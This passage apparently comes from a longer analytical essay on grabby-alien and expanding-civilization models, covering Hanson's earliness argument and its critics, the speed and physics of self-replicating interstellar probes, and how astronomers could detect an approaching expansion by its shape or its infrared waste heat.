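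The third parameter is expansion speed, and the evidence for it is that we don't see any expanding civilizations. The reason to think they exist at all is how early we appeared. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can support life, the power law makes advanced life much more likely to appear on them, so most civilizations should appear in the far future. In nearly all versions of the calculation where planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, less than 1 percent of advanced life should have appeared by now. The proposed explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have arrived early.

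In the model fitted this way, grabby civilizations control 40 to 50 percent of the universe today. Roughly one galaxy in a million gives rise to one, and our descendants would meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they spread slowly, we would probably see several of them. Since we see none, the authors concluded that they spread fast. In the model, we are more likely to see none than some if their speed is "within ∼25% of lightspeed" (above about 0.75c).

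This threshold is lower than Olson's even point of 0.79c because the two are defined differently. At 0.79c, the past light cone splits evenly between origins that would have reached us and origins we could see, however many there are. Hanson and colleagues' threshold is the speed at which half of all grabby civilizations see no others when they start. At that moment, a third to a half of the universe is occupied on average, so there is somewhat less to see than in a half-occupied universe, and a slightly lower speed gives even odds of seeing another civilization.

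The two results are exactly consistent. If the universe grows according to the simple rule used in most of the grabby-civilization analysis, Olson's geometry gives a new grabby civilization a v^(3n/(n + 1)) chance of seeing no others. The speed at which this chance is one half is 0.73c for n = 3, 0.76c for n = 6 and 0.78c for n = 12, and it approaches 0.79c as n grows.

The same formula shows how strongly an empty sky favours fast expansion. For n = 6, a new grabby civilization sees no others 76 percent of the time if civilizations expand at 0.9c, 17 percent at 0.5c and 0.3 percent at 0.1c. An empty sky is therefore good evidence for 0.9c over 0.1c, by about 280 to 1, but only modest evidence for 0.9c over 0.5c, by less than 5 to 1.

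All of this assumes that grabby civilizations exist and are common. Proponents of the observability argument start from the same empty sky, but they assume that expansions are slow enough to see and conclude that expansions are rare. We would expect an empty sky whether expansions are common and fast or just rare, so the case that they are common and fast depends on the argument from earliness.

In the model, with n = 6 and expansion at the speed of light, we should expect another civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than ten thousand civilizations never expand for each one that does. At half the speed of light, the required ratio is eight times smaller. If takeover by an expanding AI were the usual fate of civilizations, the ratio would be low, and we would probably be the first civilization in the Milky Way.

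### Objections to the argument from earliness

Much of the criticism concerns the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues from the shared history of life and Earth's surface that beings like us may have been a more predictable outcome than Carter's model implies. It presents this view as a testable alternative to the model, not a refutation. If it is right, the number of hard steps, n, could be low, and our early appearance would need much less explaining.

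Kipping made the same complaint in a video, along with two others. He said small red stars might not support creatures like us, which would remove most of the long-lived planets from the calculation. He also called the high speed a "Get Out of Jail Free card", because no experiment could show it to be false.

Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that without hard steps, it is a coincidence that intelligence took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. Planets like ours would also have produced enormous numbers of civilizations, almost none of which became visible, which he thought was very bad news about our own future. He accepted that life faces more obstacles around small stars but thought that ocean worlds there might escape most of them. He also answered that if we saw an expansion, we could measure its speed as easily if it were fast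 as if it were slow, and that we would learn sooner from engineering studies what speeds are possible. This only partly meets Kipping's point, because seeing several slow fronts would count against the claim of high speed, but seeing none would not.

Another astronomer, Avi Loeb, objected that travel near the speed of light needs unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. In the same post, Hanson replied that the high speed was inferred from data, not assumed. But evidence against such speeds would weaken the model, because slower grabby civilizations ought to be visible.

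Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with explicit prior probabilities and interpreted our early date differently. In his simplest example, planets last either 5 or 100 billion years, and we appeared on ours after 4.5 billion. If no deadline exists, this strongly favours a single hard step, because with more steps we would almost certainly have appeared on a longer-lived planet. Cook concluded that many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets are incompatible. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this restates the choice his paper had offered among a deadline, few hard steps and short-lived planets. He added that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured the last two.

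Hanson admits that two other possibilities would also explain why we appeared so early: intelligent life may require few hard evolutionary steps, or habitable planets may be short-lived. Nobody has ruled out either. Our early appearance is therefore some evidence that expanding civilizations will eventually leave no room for new ones, but it is too weak to establish that expanding civilizations exist.

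Other critics accept that such civilizations may exist but doubt that we could see them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without large visible effects, in which case seeing no frontier is much weaker evidence that none exists. Hanson has answered a similar objection by pointing out that his paper considers expansions too subtle for us to have noticed so far. If expansions are that subtle, though, we can't infer their speed from the empty sky.

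### Hart, Tipler and the absence of machines here

An older argument relies only on the fact that no machines are here, so it doesn't depend on whether we could see them coming. Michael Hart published it in 1975, and *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) summarizes it as "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Hart calculated that travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, or at most 2 million with stops. Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence and concluded that we are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

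Carl Sagan and William Newman challenged this in 1983. They questioned how fast colonization would proceed and suggested that it might spread unevenly, which could leave large regions untouched. Later computer models have explored how such gaps could form. Kipping, whose 2026 paper extends the argument to other galaxies, replies that machines should be less selective than living settlers about where they stop. He also cites the objection that any explanation that requires every civilization to behave the same way is doubtful.

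Kipping wanted the simplest possible model, partly because critics could dismiss the grabby model by disputing its hard steps. His three parameters are the rate at which "infections" start in an average galaxy, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest date one can start. An "infection" is any artificial change that spreads by itself and leaves a galaxy without observers like us. It can start in a galaxy or reach it from elsewhere, and the galaxy never recovers.

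He considered two starting dates. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest well-dated rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for intelligent life to develop, as on Earth. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which assumes that rocky planets could have formed almost from the beginning.

Very few infections are needed to fill half of the universe by today. At 0.1c with the late start, one galaxy in 240,000 must have produced an infection. With the early start, the requirement falls to one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10^17. Close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough. Spreading ten times faster cuts the required number by a factor of a thousand because the volume each infection reaches grows with the cube of its speed.

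Kipping described the half-filled state as a tipping point. Ten times as many infections would fill 99.9 percent of the universe, while a tenth as many would fill only about 7 percent. This hundredfold range is narrow compared with our uncertainty about the infection rate, so the universe is probably either nearly empty of infections or nearly full.

An appendix shows that Kipping's formula for spreading infections is the same as Olson's, so the two models differ mainly in what they assume about time and visibility. Kipping's infections appear at a constant rate from the starting date, whereas Olson's rate rises gradually to a peak. To fill half the universe at 0.1c, Olson's peak rate must be about three times the constant rate Kipping needs with a late start, and about seventeen times the rate he needs with an early one. Kipping also includes no visibility lag and does not use our arrival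 time to limit the rate.

The larger difference is that Kipping doesn't assume anyone could see an infected galaxy. He uses our own existence as evidence, which the selection effect makes harder to interpret. He accepts that even a universe 99.9 percent full would contain some observers, and that under the Self-Sampling Assumption we can infer little from our existence alone about how full it is. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, his model favours a universe about 63 percent full. That figure matches Olson's bound because both calculations maximize the same function of the rate, although for different reasons. Kipping's numbers therefore show how few expansions it would take to fill the universe, but we can't conclude from them that few have happened.

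If expanding civilizations are visible, as Olson assumes, Kipping's slow and fast cases differ in how likely we would be to see one. If infections filled half the universe and spread at 0.1c, an observer in an untouched galaxy would see several hundred of them, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero. At 0.99c, with half the universe still filled, the chance of seeing none would be 98 percent.

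## How fast could self-replicating machines spread?

Both the warning time and the chance of a sighting depend on the expansion speed, which is lower than the probe speed because machines have to stop and build. Suppose that each probe flies d light-years at probe speed u and then spends p years building and launching its successors. A hop takes d/u years of flight plus p years of work, so the front advances at

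v = d/(d/u + p)

| Hop length and pause | Probes at 0.1c | Probes at 0.5c | Probes at 0.99c | Probes at 0.999c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years, 100 years | 0.033c | 0.045c | 0.048c | 0.048c |
| 1,000 light-years, 100 years | 0.099c | 0.48c | 0.90c | 0.91c |
| 1 million light-years, 1,000 years | 0.10c | 0.50c | 0.989c | 0.998c |

Neighbouring stars in our part of the galaxy are roughly five light-years apart, so the pause between hops affects the front's speed much more than the speed of the probes does. If each pause lasts 100 years, increasing probe speed about tenfold, from 0.1c to 0.99c, increases the front's speed by less than 50%. With pauses that long, a front can reach 0.99c only if its hops are longer than about 10,000 light-years.

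Flights between galaxies last so long that the pauses between them barely reduce the overall expansion speed. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* therefore assumes that the expansion speed is close to the speed of the craft.

### Launching straight to every target

Machines can avoid most of the pauses by sending a probe from one base directly to every target. Building the base delays the expansion only once, before the probes leave, and the front then moves at their full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, called this a "high fanout" approach and noted that a distant galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one, because a probe coasts for nearly the whole journey. They estimated that two or three stages of launches would reach every star that could ever be reached from here.

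Over billions of light-years, an expansion can go faster if its probes occasionally stop to launch successors. As the universe expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, while each relaunch restores the front to full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a probe launched at 0.5c could coast at most 4.0 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today. With the same cosmological values, a front that kept relaunching at 0.5c would reach about 7.7 billion light-years. Kipping and Olson both assume a front that keeps a constant speed relative to the local galaxies, which fits relaunching better than a single long flight.

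### A plan to reach every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that any civilization able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies. They considered what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and to automate any task, and therefore to build self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence.

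The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Their power lifts rock into space, factories turn the rock into more collectors, and the new collectors send power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each batch takes five years to process and that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material. Under these assumptions, the swarm grows exponentially and uses up Mercury in 31 years. A rough recalculation from the same assumptions gives 30 to 40 years.

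Fixed launchers then accelerate the probes, so the craft need no fuel for departure. The main candidate is the coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull a projectile along, and the plan assumes that half the gun's input energy reaches the probe. Even if a probe could withstand an acceleration of 100,000 times Earth's gravity, it would need a barrel 14 million kilometres long to reach 0.5c, and one almost four times the Earth-Sun distance to reach 0.99c. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid long barrels.

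The replicator, the part that lands and copies itself, weighs 30 grams. This figure is based on a comparison with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. The upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. His probe would have needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. If probes stopped for that long every five light-years, the front could move at no more than about 0.01c.

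A launched probe also carries what it needs to stop. The plan compares four versions:

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass | Farthest reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Launches per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 104 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 690 million | 2 | 6 hours |
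| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 13.3 | 3.7 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 13.3 | 3.7 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

A complete swarm would need the six hours of the title to collect the energy for the fusion version. With 500-tonne replicators, the times increase to between 750 and 11,400 years.

The paper's arithmetic is mostly right, with a few errors. Its galaxy counts don't match the density of galaxies it states, so the counts in the table are about a tenth lower. The collection times are the paper's own and would fall by the same tenth if corrected. The paper gives the longest journey as 4.09 megaparsecs, but it should be 4.09 gigaparsecs, a thousand times farther. It also gives a kinetic energy for the one-kilogram probe that is ten times too high, though its total for all such probes is right.

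Armstrong and Sandberg also reversed the calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They found 2.6 million for probes at 0.5c that left two billion years ago, and 388 million for probes at 0.99c that left five billion years ago. These counts assume that the stated speeds are arrival speeds. If they are launch speeds instead, the counts fall to about 1.7 million and 340 million, which does not change the conclusion.

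### Energy

Launching one kilogram at 0.5c takes at least 1.4 × 10^16 joules, the energy of 3.3 million tonnes of TNT. This rises to 5.5 × 10^17 joules (131 million tonnes) at 0.99c and 1.9 × 10^18 joules (459 million tonnes) at 0.999c. The energy grows without limit as the speed approaches that of light, but it grows slowly compared with the fall in warning time. Close to the limit, each extra nine after the decimal point takes a little over three times as much energy and cuts the warning time to about a tenth. A civilization that captured all of the Sun's light and used half of it for launches could launch nearly 100,000 tonnes per second at 0.999c, so energy alone would not keep it from using very fast craft.

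Pulsars, which are fast-spinning, strongly magnetic remnants of dead stars, may also serve as natural launchers, according to *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (Osmanov, 2026). An electrically charged probe released near a pulsar would slide outward along a rotating magnetic field line, like a bead on a spinning wire, and gain speed until the field could no longer hold it. In a simplified model with straight field lines, the lightest probes leave the fastest pulsars at up to about 0.999c. Ordinary, slower pulsars still launch probes at 0.04c or more.

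The top speed applies only to probes about 20 nanometres across, the size of the smallest viruses. Osmanov accepts that probes this small could probably do only simple tasks, and larger probes would be slower. The calculation covers the launch but not dust along the way or how the probe would stop. An expansion that relied on pulsars would also have to move from pulsar to pulsar, because probes could not launch their copies this way from an ordinary star.

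Other recent papers differ on the best probe size. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, notes that small, light probes suit fast missions because they need less fuel. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) considers larger self-replicating machines more feasible with current human technology. Large replicators could still be fast, but each launch would need more fuel and braking would be much harder.

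### Gas and dust

The thin gas between the stars hits a fast craft as a beam of radiation. Each hydrogen nucleus strikes with 19 million electronvolts of energy at 0.2c, 145 million at 0.5c and 5.7 billion at 0.99c. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, explain that the particles also produce X-rays as they slow down inside a shield, so stopping them doesn't fully protect the electronics.

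Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage to craft moving at 0.05c to 0.5c. Their example was Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-scale probes to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. Interstellar hydrogen and helium mainly heat the surface, while heavier atoms such as oxygen and iron leave narrow tracks of permanent damage. On the trip to Alpha Centauri, these tracks could damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres and would do much less damage to graphite. The tracks get narrower as the craft goes faster, because a faster atom loses less energy at each point along its path.

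Dust does more harm at these speeds. Each grain blasts out a crater whose volume grows with the energy of the impact. Hoang and colleagues found that at 0.2c, dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a probe's surface on the way to Alpha Centauri, assuming the least gas and dust it is likely to meet. At the same rate, a hop of 1,000 light-years would remove at least 11 centimetres. Long hops, which a fast front needs, therefore damage a craft much more than short ones, at least inside a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg suspected that dust would prevent direct launches from the Sun to other galaxies, and suggested staging posts roughly ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way.

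Nobody knows how well such estimates hold near the speed of light. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), no theory describes what happens when a dust grain hits a solid target at these speeds. The paper concludes that a craft might need a thick, heavy shield in front, or possibly a thin layer of ice that refrigerated tubes keep renewing.

A nanoscale probe like Osmanov's would be a fast-moving dust grain. Citing earlier work, Hoang and colleagues report two main dangers for grains moving at nearly the speed of light: they can evaporate when they hit other grains, or starlight can knock out so many of their electrons that their own charge tears them apart. Osmanov's probes would already carry a large charge when they left the pulsar.

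In the emptier space between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg left out shielding and relied on numbers. They assumed that a probe could survive the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram, perhaps ten micrometres across, carries that much. If a probe with front area A travels a distance D through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the number of launches needed for one expected survivor is

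R = exp(D × A × ρ)

For the farthest galaxies, they calculated about 31 launches per target and rounded it up to 40, though their stated inputs give 34. They admitted that dust was one of the weakest parts of the plan and wrote that ten times as many large grains would make it difficult to reach beyond our local group of galaxies. But their own formula shows that with that many grains, 40 launches per target would still be enough out to about 1.4 billion light-years, although the farthest galaxies would need some 10^15 launches each.

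The assumed front area is a larger problem, because it is only one square centimetre for every version, including the 35-tonne fission probe. If most of that mass were uranium, the probe would have to be a needle about 18 kilometres long. A thicker craft would hit more dust, so it would need either a shield or many more launches.

At higher speeds, smaller and more numerous grains become dangerous. On these assumptions, the same formula gives an R for the farthest galaxies of about 30 at 0.99c, about 20,000 at 0.999c and hundreds of billions at 0.9999c. But these figures depend on the number of large grains, which Armstrong and Sandberg probably overestimated. They assumed that grains can be as large as a centimetre, though they noted that most models of interstellar dust stop near a micrometre. In the dust model that Hoang and colleagues used, grains of 15 micrometres are so rare that a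 craft would practically never meet one.

### Slowing down

A probe has to stop before it can copy itself, so a rocket must carry its braking fuel from launch. The mass it needs grows exponentially as the speed rises. The next table gives the launch mass for a 30-gram replicator. The first three rows come from Armstrong and Sandberg, and the last extends their formula to 0.999c.

| Speed to lose | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
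|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 79 g |
| 0.8c | 32 million tonnes | 14 tonnes | 208 g |
| 0.99c | 2.9 × 10^24 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |
| 0.999c | about 10^37 tonnes | about 10^15 tonnes | 24 kg |

The fission probe needed for 0.99c would outweigh Jupiter. Among rockets, only antimatter makes such speeds practical, and the plan's energy budget is based on the generous assumption that factories can turn half of the energy they use into antimatter. Armstrong and Sandberg were more worried about the fission rocket, because any loss of efficiency sharply reduces the speed from which it can stop.

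They left out magnetic sails, which could make rockets unnecessary for braking. A magnetic sail is a large magnetic field around the craft that slows it by pushing aside the charged gas ahead. In gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, a field 200 metres across would sweep up about half a kilogram per light-year, so it could brake a one-kilogram craft over a few light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg noted that a low mass makes this braking easier and a very high speed makes it harder. It is not known whether a craft that light could maintain such a field.

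The rocketless version of their plan relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probe. A probe launched at 0.99c slows to 0.1c relative to the galaxies around it only after the universe has grown seventyfold, which takes almost 70 billion years. The method is therefore useful only for reaching the most distant galaxies.

A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested dividing the craft into stages. The launcher would fire a particle accelerator at 0.999c, and on arrival the accelerator would fire a smaller probe backwards at the same speed, leaving the probe at rest. For each kilogram of probe, the accelerator would have to carry as much energy as 21 kilograms of matter would release if converted completely. It would also need a very long barrel, unless the probe could withstand far more than 100,000 times Earth's gravity. The commenter proposed that the accelerator could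 assemble itself during the flight.

### Seeds and instructions sent by light

The same thread contains more speculative ideas for reaching near-light speed. The commenter who proposed a seed at 0.999c suggested sending the instructions for what to build after it by laser. This would reduce the seed's mass, but the saving may be small. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a gram of diamond could hold 5 × 10^22 bits if two carbon isotopes represented zeros and ones, and they thought a few grams would hold all the data a replicator needed. The laser would be more useful for a seed as small as one of Osmanov's fastest probes, which could store less than 100 kilobytes even if it were solid diamond.

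Even if instructions were sent by light, the front would move through empty territory slower than light, because a receiver that can build from them would have to travel there first. The exception would be a planet whose inhabitants received the instructions and carried them out themselves.

The commenter also imagined a laser so precise that it could assemble a seed from whatever matter it struck, but thought this much less plausible. Another participant, who doubted that any solid probe could survive at 0.999c, suggested that an advanced civilization might give up atoms and exist as light. A reader objected that light waves pass through each other without interacting, which would make computation impossible. He then corrected himself, because quantum theory does allow a very slight interaction, but he didn't know whether it would be enough for computation. Physicists who had discussed the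 idea with its proposer were sceptical.

Defenders of the fast seed pointed out that particle accelerators already push matter much closer to the speed of light than 0.999c. Accelerators do this with single particles, which have far more electric charge for their mass than any machine could. Another reader objected to a proposal to brake seeds in a planet's magnetic field because a seed would have too little charge for its mass, and because a magnetic field bends the path of a charged object without slowing it. Nobody in the discussion gave a detailed method for stopping, and one defender admitted that the participants had not given the problem even five minutes of serious thought.

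### Slow fronts within a galaxy

Models of settlement within one galaxy often give much slower expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1981 study in which Newman and Sagan estimated that a civilization would take 50 million to one billion years to colonize the galactic disc. Centauri Dreams gives 300 million years for Tipler's self-replicating probes. It also reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes no faster than Voyager could reach every star within two billion years.

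Newman and Sagan's range corresponds to a front crossing 100,000 light-years at 0.0001c to 0.002c. At those speeds, the front would take 2,500 to 50,000 years to advance by one five-light-year hop. Even at 0.01c, a craft would spend only 500 of those years in flight, so most of the delay would come from how long settlers stay before moving on.

Some of these models treat expansion as diffusion, with each craft wandering from star to star in no fixed direction. Long (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Variance Explanation for the Fermi Paradox*, assumed fusion-powered probes that take 50 to 100 years to travel each step of five light-years. In his calculation, a million probes that don't multiply stop spreading about 100 light-years out after roughly 1,000 years. A random walk with such steps would need at least 20 billion years to spread 100,000 light-years. Long's estimate that probes could populate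 the galaxy in a couple of million years therefore requires them either to multiply or to keep heading outward.

A population that multiplies while its members wander at random spreads as a steady front. The standard formula for the front's speed is 2√(rD), where r is the population's growth rate and D measures how quickly individuals wander. With Long's shorter step time, a population that doubled every 5,000 years would advance at about 0.01c. If it doubled every 50 years, the formula would give slightly more than 0.1c, and the speed of the craft would become the limit. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that the expansion continues, even with imperfect copying, as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

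In other models, the expansion leaves some regions empty. Kipping describes how Geoffrey Landis applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid moves through a porous material, in 1998. If some settlements never send out others, the expansion can bypass whole regions. In 2019, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues added the motion of the stars and the possibility that some planets don't suit settlers, though planet suitability should matter less to machines. As stars move, the systems within range change, so a system that is out of reach today may be reachable later.

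Slow settlement within galaxies need not slow the spread between them much, because a base at a single star could launch probes to other galaxies long before its own galaxy was full. Slow settlement would then mainly lengthen the visibility lag.

### Would competition favour the fastest?

If machines vary and pass on their differences, the fastest spreaders should come to dominate the front, because they reach new territory first. Hanson made this argument about interstellar colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. As Armstrong and Sandberg describe it, his colonists move outward in short jumps and use up resources as they go, leaving nothing for pursuers. Over many generations, those at the front evolve to expand rapidly and save nothing for later.

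Armstrong and Sandberg replied that direct launches leave this process little time to work. A front that crosses the galaxy in five-light-year hops goes through 20,000 generations, while their plan could reach the most distant colony in as few as two steps from the original civilization. The machines might also vary too little. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that probes could protect their instructions against accumulated copying errors. This protection would also remove much of the variation that selection depends on.

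Fast expanders would hold most of the territory even without evolution. In the same time, a civilization expanding at 0.9c occupies nearly six times the volume of one expanding at 0.5c, so most occupied galaxies could belong to fast civilizations even if most civilizations were slow.

Olson argues for a common speed on grounds that don't depend on selection: the resources needed to go faster rise steeply for everyone. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) treats 0.2c as already practical for humanity, calls the common ceiling a "practical speed limit" and considers it the main factor in the net speed of expansion. Long also expects speeds to converge, but because civilizations that meet would copy each other's engines. This could only affect civilizations that had already been in contact.

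Dust and braking could make the resources needed rise with speed as steeply as Olson's argument requires, but the speed limit would depend on how a civilization solved those problems. The practical limit would be near 0.8c if fusion rockets were the only brake, but it could be 0.99c or more with antimatter or magnetic sails.

The gain from exceeding 0.99c depends on the method of travel. Over distances where cosmic expansion makes little difference, a front moving at 0.999c occupies less than 3 percent more volume in the same time than one at 0.99c. For single coasting flights to the edge of the reachable universe, the gain in volume is about a third, because the faster craft keeps its speed for longer. By Armstrong and Sandberg's formulas, an antimatter-braked probe would need about 27 times as much launch energy at 0.999c as at 0.99c, before counting any extra losses to dust. A civilization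 that could use a star's energy output might well consider the gain worth the extra energy.

A common speed limit would therefore still leave the warning time uncertain. Civilizations expanding at 0.99c and 0.999c differ in speed by less than 1 percent, so Olson could reasonably treat them as equally fast. But the slower ones would give observers ten times as much warning, and we could see about ten times as large a share of the expansions in our past light cone.

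## What would an approaching expansion look like, and could present surveys have missed it?

An expansion heading towards us would seem to move faster than it really does. As its near edge gets closer, the light has less distance to travel, so events that took many years reach us within a few. In one year, an edge moving at speed v comes v light-years nearer, and light from the end of that year arrives only 1 − v years after light from its start. The edge therefore appears to advance at

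v/(1 − v)

The expansion's apparent speed is the distance to its origin divided by the warning time, so it can exceed the speed of light even though no machine does. The apparent speed equals the speed of light for an expansion at 0.5c, and is 9 times the speed of light at 0.9c and 99 times at 0.99c.

Astrophysicists have studied this geometry since the 1960s to understand explosions that spread at nearly the speed of light, and Olson (2015) adapted it to expanding civilizations. If the origin is much farther away than the occupied region is wide, the region looks stretched towards us. At 0.9c, its near edge appears 19 times as far from the origin as its far edge does, because the light we see from the far edge left much earlier, when the region was smaller. The region also appears to widen at v/√(1 − v²), which is about 2.1c at 0.9c and 7c at 0.99c.

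Astronomers couldn't watch this happen, though, because an edge three billion light-years away that widened at 2.1c would move only about 0.014 arcseconds across the sky in a century, far too little to notice in ordinary images. They would see altered galaxies inside the region and ordinary ones outside. They could recover the region's stretched shape only by measuring the distances to the galaxies.

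### How much of the sky would it cover?

An expansion looks largest just before it arrives. Olson's formula for its apparent size then reduces to (1 − v)/2 of the whole sky, which is 45% at 0.1c, 25% at 0.5c, 5% at 0.9c and 0.5% at 0.99c. Fast expansions look small because the light from their sides left when they were much smaller. At 0.99c, the machines' territory would fill a disc only 16 degrees across just before they reached us.

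Most visible expansions would be much farther from arriving. Olson calculated the typical apparent size of the nearest one, using the rate at which expansions start that would make the date of humanity's appearance most likely. It would cover about 2.7% of the sky if expanding at 0.1c and 0.22% at 0.5c. The smaller figure is about 90 square degrees, more than 400 times the area of the full Moon.

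The total share of the sky covered depends on how many expansions there are. Olson's simplified formulas give an expected share of

1 − exp(−(1 − v)²/(4v))

at his upper limit on the rate of expansions, where machines occupy 63% of the universe. The next table sets this beside two cases from his 2015 paper.

| Our arrival among civilizations at our stage | Share of universe occupied | Sky covered at 0.1c | Sky covered at 0.5c | Sky covered at 0.9c |
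|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 6% | 11% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| At Olson's upper limit | 63% | 87% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Two standard deviations late | about 85% | 98% | 21% | 0.5% |

The occupied shares in the top and bottom rows follow from the sky shares. These occupied shares differ slightly from the ones given earlier for the same arrival times because the 2015 paper assumes that gamma-ray bursts held back life on some planets.

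These are averages over many possible skies. At 0.9c, most skies would contain no visible expansion even at the upper limit, and a visible one would cover about 0.7% of the sky on average.

Part of the sky is "covered" if a line of sight there meets altered galaxies at some distance, usually behind many ordinary ones. In Olson's model, nearly all visible expansions lie within about eight billion light-years, but most are still billions of light-years away, so a map of nearby galaxies could look entirely natural even if 87% of the sky were covered.

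### Waste heat

Whether altered galaxies stand out depends on what the machines do with their energy. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, worked out what to look for as part of a project called G-HAT, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies. They measured each flow of energy as a fraction of the starlight available:

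α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight that a civilization captures, ε is energy from other sources, γ is the waste heat it radiates, and ν is the energy it releases in other forms, such as radio signals or neutrinos. If machines run on starlight and nearly all the energy ends up as heat, γ roughly equals α. A civilization that captured a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would then turn about a tenth of the galaxy's light into infrared radiation.

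The temperature of this heat depends on the area that radiates it. For stars of total luminosity L, radiators of area A and temperature T must satisfy

αL = γσT⁴A

where σ is a physical constant. Cooler radiators let machines get more useful work out of starlight, but halving the temperature takes sixteen times the area. With starlight at 5,800 kelvin and waste heat at 290 kelvin (17 °C), machines could turn at most 95% of the energy into useful work. Cooling the radiators to 29 kelvin would raise this to 99.5%, but would take 10,000 times the area. Wright and colleagues therefore considered temperatures between about 150 and 600 kelvin reasonable.

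A warm surface shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 2,900 micrometres divided by its temperature in kelvin. This peak is at about 5 micrometres for a surface at 600 kelvin, 10 at 290 and 19 at 150. These wavelengths are all in the mid-infrared, which NASA's WISE satellite mapped over the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres.

Stars emit little light at longer mid-infrared wavelengths, so even modest waste heat makes a large difference there. In one example, machines capture 15% of the light of 4,000-kelvin stars and radiate it at 255 kelvin. Wright and colleagues' approximation gives a galaxy nearly 600 times as bright in the mid-infrared, but it works best at longer wavelengths. Their fuller equation gives about 30 times at 12 micrometres and 135 times at 22. Any of these increases would be much easier to detect than a 15% loss of visible light.

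Dust complicates the search because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. When Wright and colleagues fitted an ordinary spiral galaxy as though it were a dust-free galaxy full of machines, the fit put waste heat at 20% of its starlight. For a galaxy with less gas, the figure was 7%. Few real galaxies had figures above 40%, so a simple search can pick out only civilizations that use more than that share of their galaxy's starlight. In dust-free elliptical galaxies, it could detect a civilization using only a few percent.

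Some machines might produce little heat of this kind. They could store energy by moving stars, though not indefinitely, or release it as neutrinos. Others could produce much more heat than starlight could supply. Olson mentions engines powered by small artificial black holes, which could leave a galaxy's visible light unchanged while making it brighter at other wavelengths. Whether an AI would try to hide its energy use is a separate question from what telescopes can detect.

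### The craft themselves

The leading probes would be extremely faint. At 0.99c, gas with one atom per cubic centimetre would heat each square centimetre of a probe's front with roughly 200 watts. The probe's motion would concentrate the glow ahead of it, so to observers directly in its path it would look about as bright as an eight-megawatt lamp. A billion such probes together would still look about fifty billion times fainter than the Sun at the same distance.

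A probe would also scatter the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. At 0.99c, it would raise the frequency of radiation reflected straight ahead about 200-fold, from microwaves to infrared. The reflected radiation could be a distinctive signal, but for a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre it would be more than a billion times weaker than the heating from gas of that density.

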